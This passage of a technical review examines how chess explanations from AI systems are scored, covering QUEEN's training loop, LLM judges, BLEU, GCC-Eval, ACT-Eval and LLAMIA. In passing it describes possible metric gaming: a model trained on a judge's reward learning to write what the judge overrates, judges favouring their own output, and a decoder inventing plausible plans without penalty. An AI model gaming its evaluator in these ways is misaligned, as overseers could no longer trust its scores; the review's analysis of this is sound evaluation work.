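| Seeds | PAWN-1 | PAWN-2 | PAWN-3 | PAWN-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol's explanations | 1782 | 2024 | 2187 | 2346 |
| Hand-written terms | 2115 | 2432 | 2476 | 2497 |

The variant started more than 300 points higher and was still 151 ahead at PAWN-4, though it had gained little in the last two rounds. The loop evidently doesn't need a frontier model to start. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that high-quality explanations don't need one either, but they published no coherence scores for the variant, and ratings can't establish the quality of explanations.

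Those scores would be useful because the templates tie every reason in the seeds to a program's calculation. If false reasons came mainly from Sol, this variant should have far fewer. Its one published explanation still contains an error. It says a black bishop on d6 is on "the long diagonal", but the long diagonals run from corner to corner and neither includes d6. Qwen still merges the explanations in this version, so errors can enter after seeding.

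### Sound moves with false reasons

To assess the prose, Bhaskar and colleagues had Sol, at high effort, score each explanation from 1 to 5 on structural coherence, conceptual coherence and fluency of the writing. Structural coherence concerns the moves and variations. Conceptual coherence concerns ideas such as forks, pins and leads in development, and whether they are present.

| Model | Structural | Conceptual | Fluency |
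|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

The abstract's statement that QUEEN's explanations approach Sol's in coherence is true of the structural score but not of conceptual coherence, where QUEEN scores 0.85 below Sol and also below Luna, a much weaker player. On the judge's scale, a 3 means the explanation contains serious false motifs that don't change the overall verdict, and a 2 means most of its concepts are false.

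Sol judged its own explanations alongside the others, and it was also QUEEN's teacher model. Language models tend to favour their own output, which is why Dionisopoulos and colleagues excluded their judge's own answers when they compared its scores with human experts' scores. Sol's lead over Gemini may therefore be partly due to bias. QUEEN's low score is harder to dismiss as bias, because Gemini and Luna, which are different models from the judge, also scored higher than QUEEN.

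Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that this happens because false motifs can pass from one round to the next through the merged explanations. The steps of the loop make this plausible. Suppose a child explanation calls a good knight move a fork when the knight attacks only one piece. The move passes Stockfish's check. Qwen's instructions forbid it to add chess knowledge or repair the analysis, so it can't invent new errors, but it can't correct existing ones either. The final filter compares two moves, so the false fork enters the training set and the next model learns to write it. No step penalises the false label, so explanations that contain the same moves have the same chance of surviving whether their reasons are true or false.

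The published example from QUEEN has an error of this kind. It recommends Qc2 in the position used above and describes Black's knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. Scoring the move with Stockfish would not reveal the error, because it doesn't affect whether Qc2 is a good move.

Only the final model has a published conceptual score, so it is unclear how much the loop itself contributes. If PAWN-1 had scored 3.5, the seven rounds would have made the prose worse while improving the moves. If it had scored 2.7, the more likely causes of the weak prose would be the small seed set and the three-billion-parameter language model. Scoring the explanations of all eight versions with the same judge could settle this.

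Other experiments also find that moves and reasons can improve separately. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a text-only model to name the best move and then rewarded it for correct answers. Its accuracy at picking the best of five moves rose from 29% to 60%, but a judge's average score for its reasoning fell from 5.0 to 2.2 out of 10, and the reasoning often no longer matched the chosen move. The reasoning score did not fall for a model trained on whole lines (4.9 before and 5.1 after), which lends some support to QUEEN's use of PVs.

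They also found that in the model whose reasoning got worse, the share of legal moves among those it mentioned rose from 48% to 83%, although nothing in training rewarded factual accuracy. Rewarding good moves can evidently remove some false statements about moves as a side effect, but this may not carry over to statements about motifs.

A familiar motif in the explanation doesn't indicate a good move, either. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested GPT-4.1-mini on endgame puzzles. In rook endings, its move was correct 14.3% of the time when the explanation mentioned none of the expected motifs and 9.2% when it mentioned at least one. The sample was small, with 56 rook endings and three prompts for each, so the difference may be due to chance, but there was certainly no large benefit.

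Engines can help to test reasons if researchers set up the test differently. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) turns each motif into a small program and checks whether it separates good continuations from bad ones in positions the model hasn't seen. When prompted directly, Sol scored 6.2% on this test. This score is a reason for caution about using Sol both to write the seeds and to judge the concepts, though a motif can be true of a position and still fail to generalise.

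### Short lines, easy positions and a familiar marker

The no-mistake rate also depends on the length of the PV, because each extra move is another chance to make a mistake, and Bhaskar and colleagues state no minimum length. If QUEEN's PVs in general positions are all seven half-moves long, like the one in the published example, a no-mistake rate of 66.6% means that about 6% of the moves after the first are mistakes. Cutting every PV to four half-moves would then raise the rate to about 80% without making the moves any better.

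The loop may even encourage this. Step 5 cuts each child's PV before its first mistake, sometimes leaving only the root move, so the model trains on shorter lines wherever it made a mistake. The simplest remedy is to report the no-mistake rate separately for each half-move, along with how many PVs reach it.

Forced moves also raise the score. If the opponent has only one legal reply, a decoder that names a legal move must be right, and an obvious recapture is almost as easy to predict. Excluding moves with no real alternative would make the score fairer.

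In some positions, nearly every move passes the no-mistake test. By Lichess's formula, a player whose lead drops from eight pawns to five loses only 8.7 points of Win%, too little to count as a mistake. In quiet positions, many moves are about equally good. Random legal moves would therefore have a first-move no-mistake rate well above zero, and QUEEN's 97.1% should appear next to that rate.

A principal variation (PV) without mistakes also doesn't show why the other moves are worse. Bhaskar and colleagues want explanations to analyse the alternatives, but the no-mistake rate measures only the PV. They define structural coherence partly as whether an explanation covers the reasonable alternatives. However, the prompt they gave the judge is mostly about illegal and mistaken moves, so skipping an important alternative may not lower an explanation's score.

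Stockfish both filtered QUEEN's training data and scored its answers, with the same 10% cut-off. The scoring search was ten times larger, so it should catch some errors that the filter missed, but two searches by the same program make many of the same errors. If Stockfish undervalues a kind of move, training steers QUEEN away from it, and QUEEN then scores better for avoiding it. The frontier models were not trained on data filtered this way, so they would lack this advantage, which matters most for moves near the cut-off.

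Games are a more independent test because their results don't depend on Stockfish's evaluations. But half of QUEEN's opponents were versions of Stockfish, and its training included positions from tens of thousands of games against Stockfish with similar search limits. Separate ratings against the Stockfish and Leela opponents would show whether QUEEN had learned to beat Stockfish in particular. For the fixed positions, a strong engine that played no part in the training could rescore the same answers.

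## Checking free-text commentary

Stockfish can check the moves that QUEEN recommends, but not the sentences around them. Checking whether a decoder's prose is true requires a way to score free text. Programs that comment on chess games have existed for years, but most methods for scoring them did not measure whether their comments were true.

### Word overlap and human ratings

Harsh Jhamtani and colleagues collected the usual dataset for this task in 2018 from GameKnot, a chess site whose members annotate games. It has 11,578 games and 298,000 pairs of moves and comments, according to *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (Zang, Yu and Wan, 2019). Jhamtani and colleagues trained a text generator on features such as which pieces attack each other, and scored its comments with BLEU, which measures word overlap with human text.

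BLEU measures how closely a comment's wording matches a human comment, not whether the comment is true. Suppose the human comment is "the knight on f3 attacks the pawn on e5", and a program writes the same sentence with d5 in place of e5. The two share eight of nine words and seven of eight word pairs, which gives a BLEU-2 of about 0.88, but the program's comment is false on any board because a knight on f3 doesn't attack d5. "White threatens to win a central pawn" might well be true, but it scores zero because it shares only one word and no word pairs with the human comment.

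In 2019, Zang and colleagues built an early system similar to today's decoders. They trained a neural chess engine together with the text generators, which received the engine's internal representation of the board instead of its printed scores. For comments about plans, the engine first played out the next few moves against itself. BLEU scores improved on most types of comment.

Their human ratings bore little relation to BLEU, however. Ten paid workers who played chess rated comments from each system on a five-point scale. Simple templates averaged 4.03 for accuracy, slightly above the best neural system (3.91) and the human comments (3.88). Yet when comparing two moves, the templates had a BLEU-4 of 0.11%, against 2% to 3% for the new neural systems. The templates did worse on insight, with 3.02 against 3.51. A program can easily be accurate if it sticks to safe statements, so an accuracy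 score needs to be paired with a measure of how much the commentary covers.

In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022) relied on human preferences instead. In training, small models extracted tags from each human comment, such as whether the commentator called the move good and which alternative they suggested. A language model then learned to write the comment from the position, the move and the tags. When the system commented on a new game, Leela, a strong engine, supplied the verdict on the move and the suggested alternative, but the language model generated the rest itself.

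Crowdworkers preferred comments from the model with tags to those from the 2018 system in 72% to 75% of samples. Compared with the same kind of model without tags, they preferred the tagged model in only 54% to 59% of samples for all three types of comment tested. Each comparison used 100 samples, so 54% could be chance. In one published example, the comment correctly calls a move good but gives a false reason. Lee and colleagues also found that crowdworkers sometimes rejected accurate comments because they disagreed with Leela about the move.

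### Concept-guided commentary and GCC-Eval

Two years later, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, presented both a commentary generator and an automatic judge. The generator takes concepts from a chess network's activations and gives them to GPT-4o as hints. It works as follows:

1. Stockfish 8, an old version with hand-written evaluation terms, scores 200,000 positions for each of 21 concepts, such as White's king safety or Black's passed pawns.
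2. For each concept, the researchers keep the 5% of positions with the highest scores and the 5% with the lowest, 20,000 in all.
3. They run Leela's T78 network on these positions and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, using the last layer before the policy and value outputs. The classifier's direction, $w_k$, is the concept vector.
4. To comment on a move that leads from position $s$ to position $s'$, the program computes how much each concept changes:

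$$\Delta_k = w_k \cdot h(s') - w_k \cdot h(s),$$

where $h$ stands for the activations. The concepts that change most go into GPT-4o's prompt, together with an engine evaluation and a list of the attacks on the opponent's pieces.

The classifiers are 91% accurate on average, but they were built to separate extreme positions. A single move usually changes a concept only a little, and that accuracy doesn't guarantee that the vectors rank small changes correctly. The hints also describe how T78's representation changes after a move. Since the moves came from human games on GameKnot, that change may have nothing to do with why the player chose the move.

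The judge, GCC-Eval, is a GPT model that marks each comment from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. For relevance and completeness, its prompt includes the engine's evaluation, the expected reply and the two best moves. The final mark is an average weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p(s).$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a mark of 4 and 0.3 to a mark of 5, the score is 4.3.

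GCC-Eval does not score correctness. This is a serious gap, because the five chess players in the paper's human study agreed more about correctness than about the other four qualities. Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.54 for correctness and between 0.18 and 0.25 for the others. Each player rated 250 comments, five for each of 50 moves. The table compares some of their ratings with GCC-Eval's, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

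| Source of the comments | Correctness (players) | Relevance (players) | Relevance (GCC-Eval) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameKnot members | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 15.6 |
| The 2018 system | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with an engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 28.5 |

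Giving GPT-4o the concepts cut the share of its comments that referred to illegal moves or missing pieces from 46% to 20%, but did not reduce the share that wrongly evaluated the move or position (32% without the concepts, 34% with them). The 2018 system's high correctness is less impressive than it looks, because its comments are short and cover very little.

GCC-Eval's relevance marks match the players' for the first two sources but are 0.22 to 0.30 higher than the players' for everything GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o's unaided comments were the least correct, yet GCC-Eval still rated them far above the human ones. Kim and colleagues show that GCC-Eval's marks correlate with human ratings at between 0.40 and 0.56, while BLEU's correlations were mostly around zero or negative. GCC-Eval is therefore the better measure of the two, but its bias towards GPT-4o's comments could easily lead it to favour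 fluent errors.

### Splitting commentary into claims

ACT-Eval, which Hebbar and colleagues published in August 2026, scores statements one at a time. GPT-5.4 first splits the commentary into atomic claims, then splits each claim into sub-claims that a tool can check. Each claim has to include every move that leads to it. "White can capture on g6" is useless alone if the commentary meant the position two moves later, so the claim becomes "After Nxd7 Nh5, White can capture the bishop on g6." The splitting step drops history, general chess wisdom and vague judgements such as "creates pressure".

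A smaller model then labels each sub-claim by type, such as a threat, a plan or a statement about where a piece stands. The label determines which instructions the judge receives. The judge, also GPT-5.4, must call at least one of 17 tools before giving a verdict.

| Group | Tools | What they return |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 5 | The piece on a square, legal moves, checks, material, where a type of piece stands |
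| Attack and defence | 5 | Squares a piece attacks, attackers and defenders of a square, pins, threats |
| Geometry | 2 | Whether squares share a line, whether a file is open |
| Variations | 1 | The position after a sequence of moves |
| Engine | 4 | Stockfish's evaluations, best moves and comparisons of moves |

One of the paper's examples is the claim that a queen move to e4 (Qe4) centralises the queen, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The judge checks three sub-claims:

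- "Qe4 centralises the queen" is true. The tools show that the queen moved from b1 to e4.
- "Qe4 attacks b4" is false. The tool that lists the squares attacked from e4 does not return b4. The two squares are on the same row, so a piece on c4 or d4 must be in the way.
- "The queen can enter along the e-file" is false, because a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

To catch the second error, the judge has to know both how a queen moves and what stands between e4 and b4, and a language model without tools often loses track of the latter. One false sub-claim makes the whole claim false, so this claim is false even though its statement about centralising the queen is correct.

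The judge's instructions are deliberately generous with informal language. "Wins a piece" refers to the material balance after the expected recaptures, and a move is "forced" if every alternative is at least as bad. They also count "threatens X" as true if X is a legal move, even if it would achieve nothing. This test is much weaker than passing for the side to move and checking what the opponent would gain.

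### Matching expert points and scoring the result

In the last stage, the judge compares the commentary with points that a strong annotator made about the same move. These expert points exist for 125 of the 325 positions, 75 from Irving Chernev's textbook *Logical Chess* and 50 from a Lichess study of the 2026 Candidates Tournament. A language model extracted the points and people reviewed them. The other 200 cases come from positions where a network that imitates human players predicts a substantial chance of error. Half of these cases use the best move and half use the likely mistake.

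ACT-Eval reports three scores. Factual precision is the share of checkable claims that are entirely correct. Atomic recall is the share of expert points that the commentary covers. The third score, which excludes the marginal cases discussed earlier, measures whether the commentary identifies bad moves.

A commentary can be true and still cover none of the expert points. In one example, Black's queen gives check on h4. White's king has to go to g1, because blocking with the bishop on h3 allows mate. Black's rook then captures on g2 with check and uncovers an attack on White's queen. One commentary explains this and has a recall of 100%. Another describes the queen's active position and the mate on h3, but not the capture on g2. Its statements are defensible, but its recall is 0%. Such a low score can be too harsh, because a commentary gets no credit for a good idea outside the expert points.

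The third score is F1, the usual way to combine two rates:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here $P$ is the share of criticised moves that were bad, and $R$ is the share of bad moves that the commentary criticised. Only 41 of the 265 moves in this test were bad, so commentary that never criticises a move is right 84.5% of the time but has an F1 of 0.

### Results with and without tools

The generators had to explain each move to an intermediate player. Four of them did this both with only the position and with access to the chess tools. Where a cell has two figures, the first is without tools and the second is with them.

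| Model | False sub-claims | Claims entirely correct | Expert points covered | F1 for bad moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0%, 9.2% | 53.9%, 59.4% | 44.6%, 44.0% | 12.5, 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8%, 13.4% | 55.3%, 56.4% | 45.3%, 58.3% | 22.2, 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8%, 7.5% | 74.3%, 74.1% | 58.2%, 60.9% | 22.2, 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7%, 14.4% | 40.5%, 57.1% | 30.1%, 57.2% | 23.3, 64.3 |
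| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | 24.7% | 16.0% | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | 22.0% | 13.9% | 27.6 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 date from March and April 2026, so newer models may well make fewer errors, but the types of error will probably change less. The small Qwen models put pieces on the wrong squares and suggested illegal moves. The frontier models mostly avoided these errors but lost track of the board in long variations. With tools, the remaining errors were mainly tactical, such as missing a defence.

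Without tools, the models could hardly tell good moves from bad ones. GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, of which five were bad, while 39 moves picked at random would have included about six bad ones. Calling every move bad would have given an F1 of 26.8, more than double GPT-5.4's score. With tools, GPT-5.4's F1 rose to 97.6, which shows that it can repeat an engine's evaluation. That is useful in a commentator, but it is no evidence that GPT-5.4 understands the position better.

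The effect of tools on factual correctness depends on the measure. Tools more than halved GPT-5.4's rate of false sub-claims but raised its share of entirely correct claims by only 5.5 percentage points. That share barely changed for Claude and Gemini. Hebbar and colleagues emphasise the first measure when they conclude that tools greatly improve factual correctness.

Uncheckable statements may explain part of this mismatch. The paper excludes purely strategic claims, but it counts a claim as correct only if every sub-claim is verifiably correct. It is unclear how it treats a claim that combines a verified fact with an uncheckable opinion. The judge's instructions add to the risk of confusion because they assign uncheckable statements the value "false", and only a separate confidence field distinguishes these from real errors. If mixed claims count as incorrect, the precision scores are too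 low.

The results for Gemini and DeepSeek also seem to come from fewer positions than the 325 in the table's heading. With tools, Gemini caught 45.0% of the bad moves, which matches nine out of 20 but no whole number out of 41. A separate comparison on 225 positions gives error rates of 7.5% for Gemini and 9.5% for GPT-5.4, so at least the order of these two models doesn't depend on the discrepancy.

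### Fluent errors and GCC-Eval

Hebbar and colleagues tested whether the older judge, GCC-Eval, overlooks errors by running it and ACT-Eval on 500 commentaries. According to ACT-Eval, at least half of the checkable sub-claims were false in 264 of them. GCC-Eval scored 39.8% of these 264 at least 4 out of 5 for relevance and 25.0% that high for completeness.

The comparison is a little unfair to GCC-Eval, whose relevance score measures whether a comment is about the move, not whether it is true. The setup may also differ, because Hebbar and colleagues describe GCC-Eval as also using a human reference comment, which the prompts published by Kim and colleagues don't include. But people use such scores as a general measure of quality, and the result is a clear warning against that. The warning applies equally to QUEEN's coherence scores, which are also overall scores given by a language model.

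### How reliable is ACT-Eval's judge?

Four players with Lichess blitz ratings between 1800 and 2200 checked 50 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had accepted 15 of the claims and rejected 35. The players agreed with 83% to 94% of the rejections but only 14% to 57% of the acceptances, depending on the player.

Part of the disagreement arises because the analysis counted the players' "mostly correct" answers as incorrect, since ACT-Eval also fails a claim for a single error. With only 15 accepted claims, the percentages are also rough, but they suggest that many claims pass when they should fail. If a commentary has a measured precision of 60%, but half of its accepted claims contain an error and one in ten of its rejected claims is correct, its true precision is 34%.

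Hebbar and colleagues say the judge's agreement with people falls within the range of agreement between people. The judge agreed with the four players an average of 74.5% of the time, while pairs of players agreed with each other between 73% and 91% of the time. But most claims in the sample were false, which makes high raw agreement easy to achieve. If a player rejected more than half of the claims that ACT-Eval's judge accepted, a judge that rejected every claim would have agreed with that player more often than ACT-Eval's judge did.

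The tools help the judge catch false claims. On 29 claims that all four players confidently called false, the judge missed 21% with tools and the same model missed 48% without them. The judge's coverage scores also agree fairly well with the players'. On 25 commentaries, its recall scores correlated with two players' at 0.73 and 0.75, and the two players' scores correlated with each other at 0.84. The judge was stricter, with an average recall of 33%, compared with 41% and 47% for the two players.

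The judge sometimes makes mistakes even when every tool returns the right answer. One commentary stated that after Black's knight moves to c6, White cannot prevent it from going to b4. The judge tried several replies for White, and the knight could still go to b4 after each one. This supports the claim, but the judge took it as a refutation. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same claim, it tested the obvious defence, a pawn move to a3, found that the move made White's position considerably worse, and correctly accepted the claim.

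Changing the judge also changes the scores. When Gemini replaced GPT-5.4 as judge, GPT-5.4's error rate rose from 9.5% to 12.8%, while Gemini's fell from 7.5% to 3.2%. Gemini ranked first under both judges. Hebbar and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 had wrongly rejected some valid Gemini claims, which would explain some of the drop, but Gemini's judging could also be biased toward its own writing. An ACT-Eval error rate should therefore be reported with the name of the judge.

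### Scoring a description by playing from it

In their July 2026 study, Cui and colleagues measure how much a description helps a player instead of judging the text itself. A language model describes a strategy for a chess puzzle, and a player tries to solve the puzzle with that description. Stockfish evaluates the final position, and the description's value is the improvement over the same player's result without it. The test tries several replies by the opponent and follows the one that the player handles worst.

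The first experiment used 100 Lichess puzzles, with the language model o3 as one of the players. The scores are winning chances from 0 to 1.

| What o3 received | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the position | 0.622 |
| A list of concepts, such as "fork" | 0.611 |
| A description written by o3 from the engine's moves | 0.813 |
| The same description after three rounds of revision | 0.851 |
| The engine's moves as structured data | 0.851 |
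| (Stockfish playing for itself) | 0.877 |

Concept names alone did not help o3, which suggests that explanations consisting mostly of motifs may be of limited use, since a player who learns that there is a fork still has to find it. The value of a description also depends partly on who receives it. A weaker language model, gpt-oss-120b, improved from 0.195 to 0.320 with the list of concepts, and reached 0.580 with a description that named the moves.

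Thirty university students then played 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics. They scored 0.437 without help, 0.531 with the book's explanations and 0.513 with o3's. When the test included only the opponent's best reply, they scored higher with o3's explanations (0.604) than with the book's (0.573). Evidently, o3's explanations described the main line well but prepared the students less well for other replies. Both differences between the book's explanations and o3's are small compared with the variation between students. When o3 played the puzzles, it scored higher with its own explanations than with the book's in both versions of the test, so a language model is an imperfect substitute for human readers.

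Playing from a description tests whether it is useful, but a useful description can still contain false statements. In one puzzle from the student study, o3 correctly recommends capturing on d5 with the queen but says this wins a pawn, when the piece on d5 is a knight. One participant noticed errors of this kind. Such an error would lower the score only if it led someone to play a worse move, whereas ACT-Eval would catch it with one call to the tool that identifies the piece on a square.

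The method could be adapted to a decoder by testing whether a reader of the decoder's description can predict Leela's moves, including its mistakes, rather than whether the reader plays well. A good description should then lead the reader to predict weaker moves in some of the positions where Leela errs.

### LLAMIA's commentary scores

The commentary task in LLAMIA's benchmark comes from Agadmator, a chess YouTube channel. Harini and colleagues transcribed 1,900 narrated games, about 500 hours of video, and had GPT-4o match each passage to the moves it describes. They kept a passage only if its moves came in the same order as in the game. They held out 100 games for testing, favouring videos with few views to reduce the chance that a language model had already seen the transcripts.

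A language-model judge marks each passage on the same four qualities as GCC-Eval, and its prompt includes lines from Leela and the original transcript. This judge produced the scores given earlier, 0.75 for LLAMIA and 0.40 for its text-only twin, but its marks were also the reward in reinforcement learning. If LLAMIA learned to write in a way the judge overrates, the reported score would rise, and readers couldn't tell why from the score alone. Invented details also lower the score only slightly if they sound relevant.

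The judge and LLAMIA also depend on the same network. LLAMIA reads Leela's activations, and the judge compares the commentary with Leela's lines. When Leela misjudges a position, commentary that repeats the error may score better than commentary that corrects it.

These problems don't account for LLAMIA's whole lead. A version with the board tokens but no reinforcement learning scored 0.58, well above the 0.40 of the twin, which was trained by reinforcement learning with this reward. Adding reinforcement learning to LLAMIA raised its score from 0.58 to 0.75, but this rise is harder to interpret. In the related task of explaining single moves, reinforcement learning also raised BLEU-2 from 38.5 to 45.8, even though BLEU was not the reward. That is mild evidence of real improvement, because BLEU has little to do with truth.

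A study with 12 players, all rated at least 1700, gives independent support. The players preferred LLAMIA's commentary to its twin's in 72.2% of 180 judgements. Each player made about 15 judgements, so the total is weaker evidence than 180 independent opinions, but the preference is probably real. LLAMIA led by 1.7 points for insight and 1.1 for accuracy. Harini and colleagues describe the two systems' factual accuracy as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 1.1 points on an ordinary rating scale. Running ACT-Eval on both sets of commentaries would show how many false statements each contains.

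### True commentary and faithful commentary

A commentary could get a perfect score from ACT-Eval without being a faithful report of the agent. The splitting step discards statements about what a player feared or intended because they are not facts about the board. That is reasonable for teaching material, but in a decoder's output these may be the statements that describe the agent. If a plan passes this step, the judge accepts it as long as the moves are possible. A decoder could therefore invent a plausible plan for Leela in every position without lowering its score.

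A faithful report can also fail the test. Suppose Leela's activations represent an attack on b4, but a piece on c4 blocks that attack on the real board. A decoder that reports the attack describes the network correctly, but ACT-Eval would mark the statement false. The decoder would score higher if it ignored the activations and described the real board.

### A procedure with three verdicts

A safer way to score a decoder's commentary is to keep true, false and uncheckable statements apart from the beginning:

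1. Split the commentary into claims, with the full move sequence in each. Have a person compare a sample with the original text, because a claim that has lost its context may look false.
2. Put claims about the agent in a separate list. "The rook can reach h4" is about the board, but "Leela expects the rook to reach h4" is about the network.
3. For each claim about the board, decide what would settle it before running any check. Let a program compare the result with the claim wherever the question is exact, such as whether a queen attacks a square, so that no language model can misread the tool's answer.
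4. Mark a claim false if any part is false, uncheckable if no part is false but some part can't be checked, and true only if every part is true.
5. Report all three counts, along with the number of expert points covered.
6. Have people recheck a random sample from each of the three groups, and publish the error rate for each group.

The third count matters because a decoder can avoid errors by being vague. The counts in this example are invented.

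| Commentary | True | False | Uncheckable | Precision without the uncheckable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 12 | 3 | 5 | 80% |
| Vague | 4 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

The vague commentary scores higher on precision alone, although it contains a third as many true statements. If training rewarded precision, the decoder would probably learn to write more sentences about pressure and coordination and fewer about specific squares.

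Claims about the agent need their own ground truth. One pass of the network can settle the claim "Leela prefers the pawn capture on g7". The claim "Leela prefers it because the pawn on g2 makes the king look safe" should stay in the uncheckable column until someone has tested it with an experiment on the activations.
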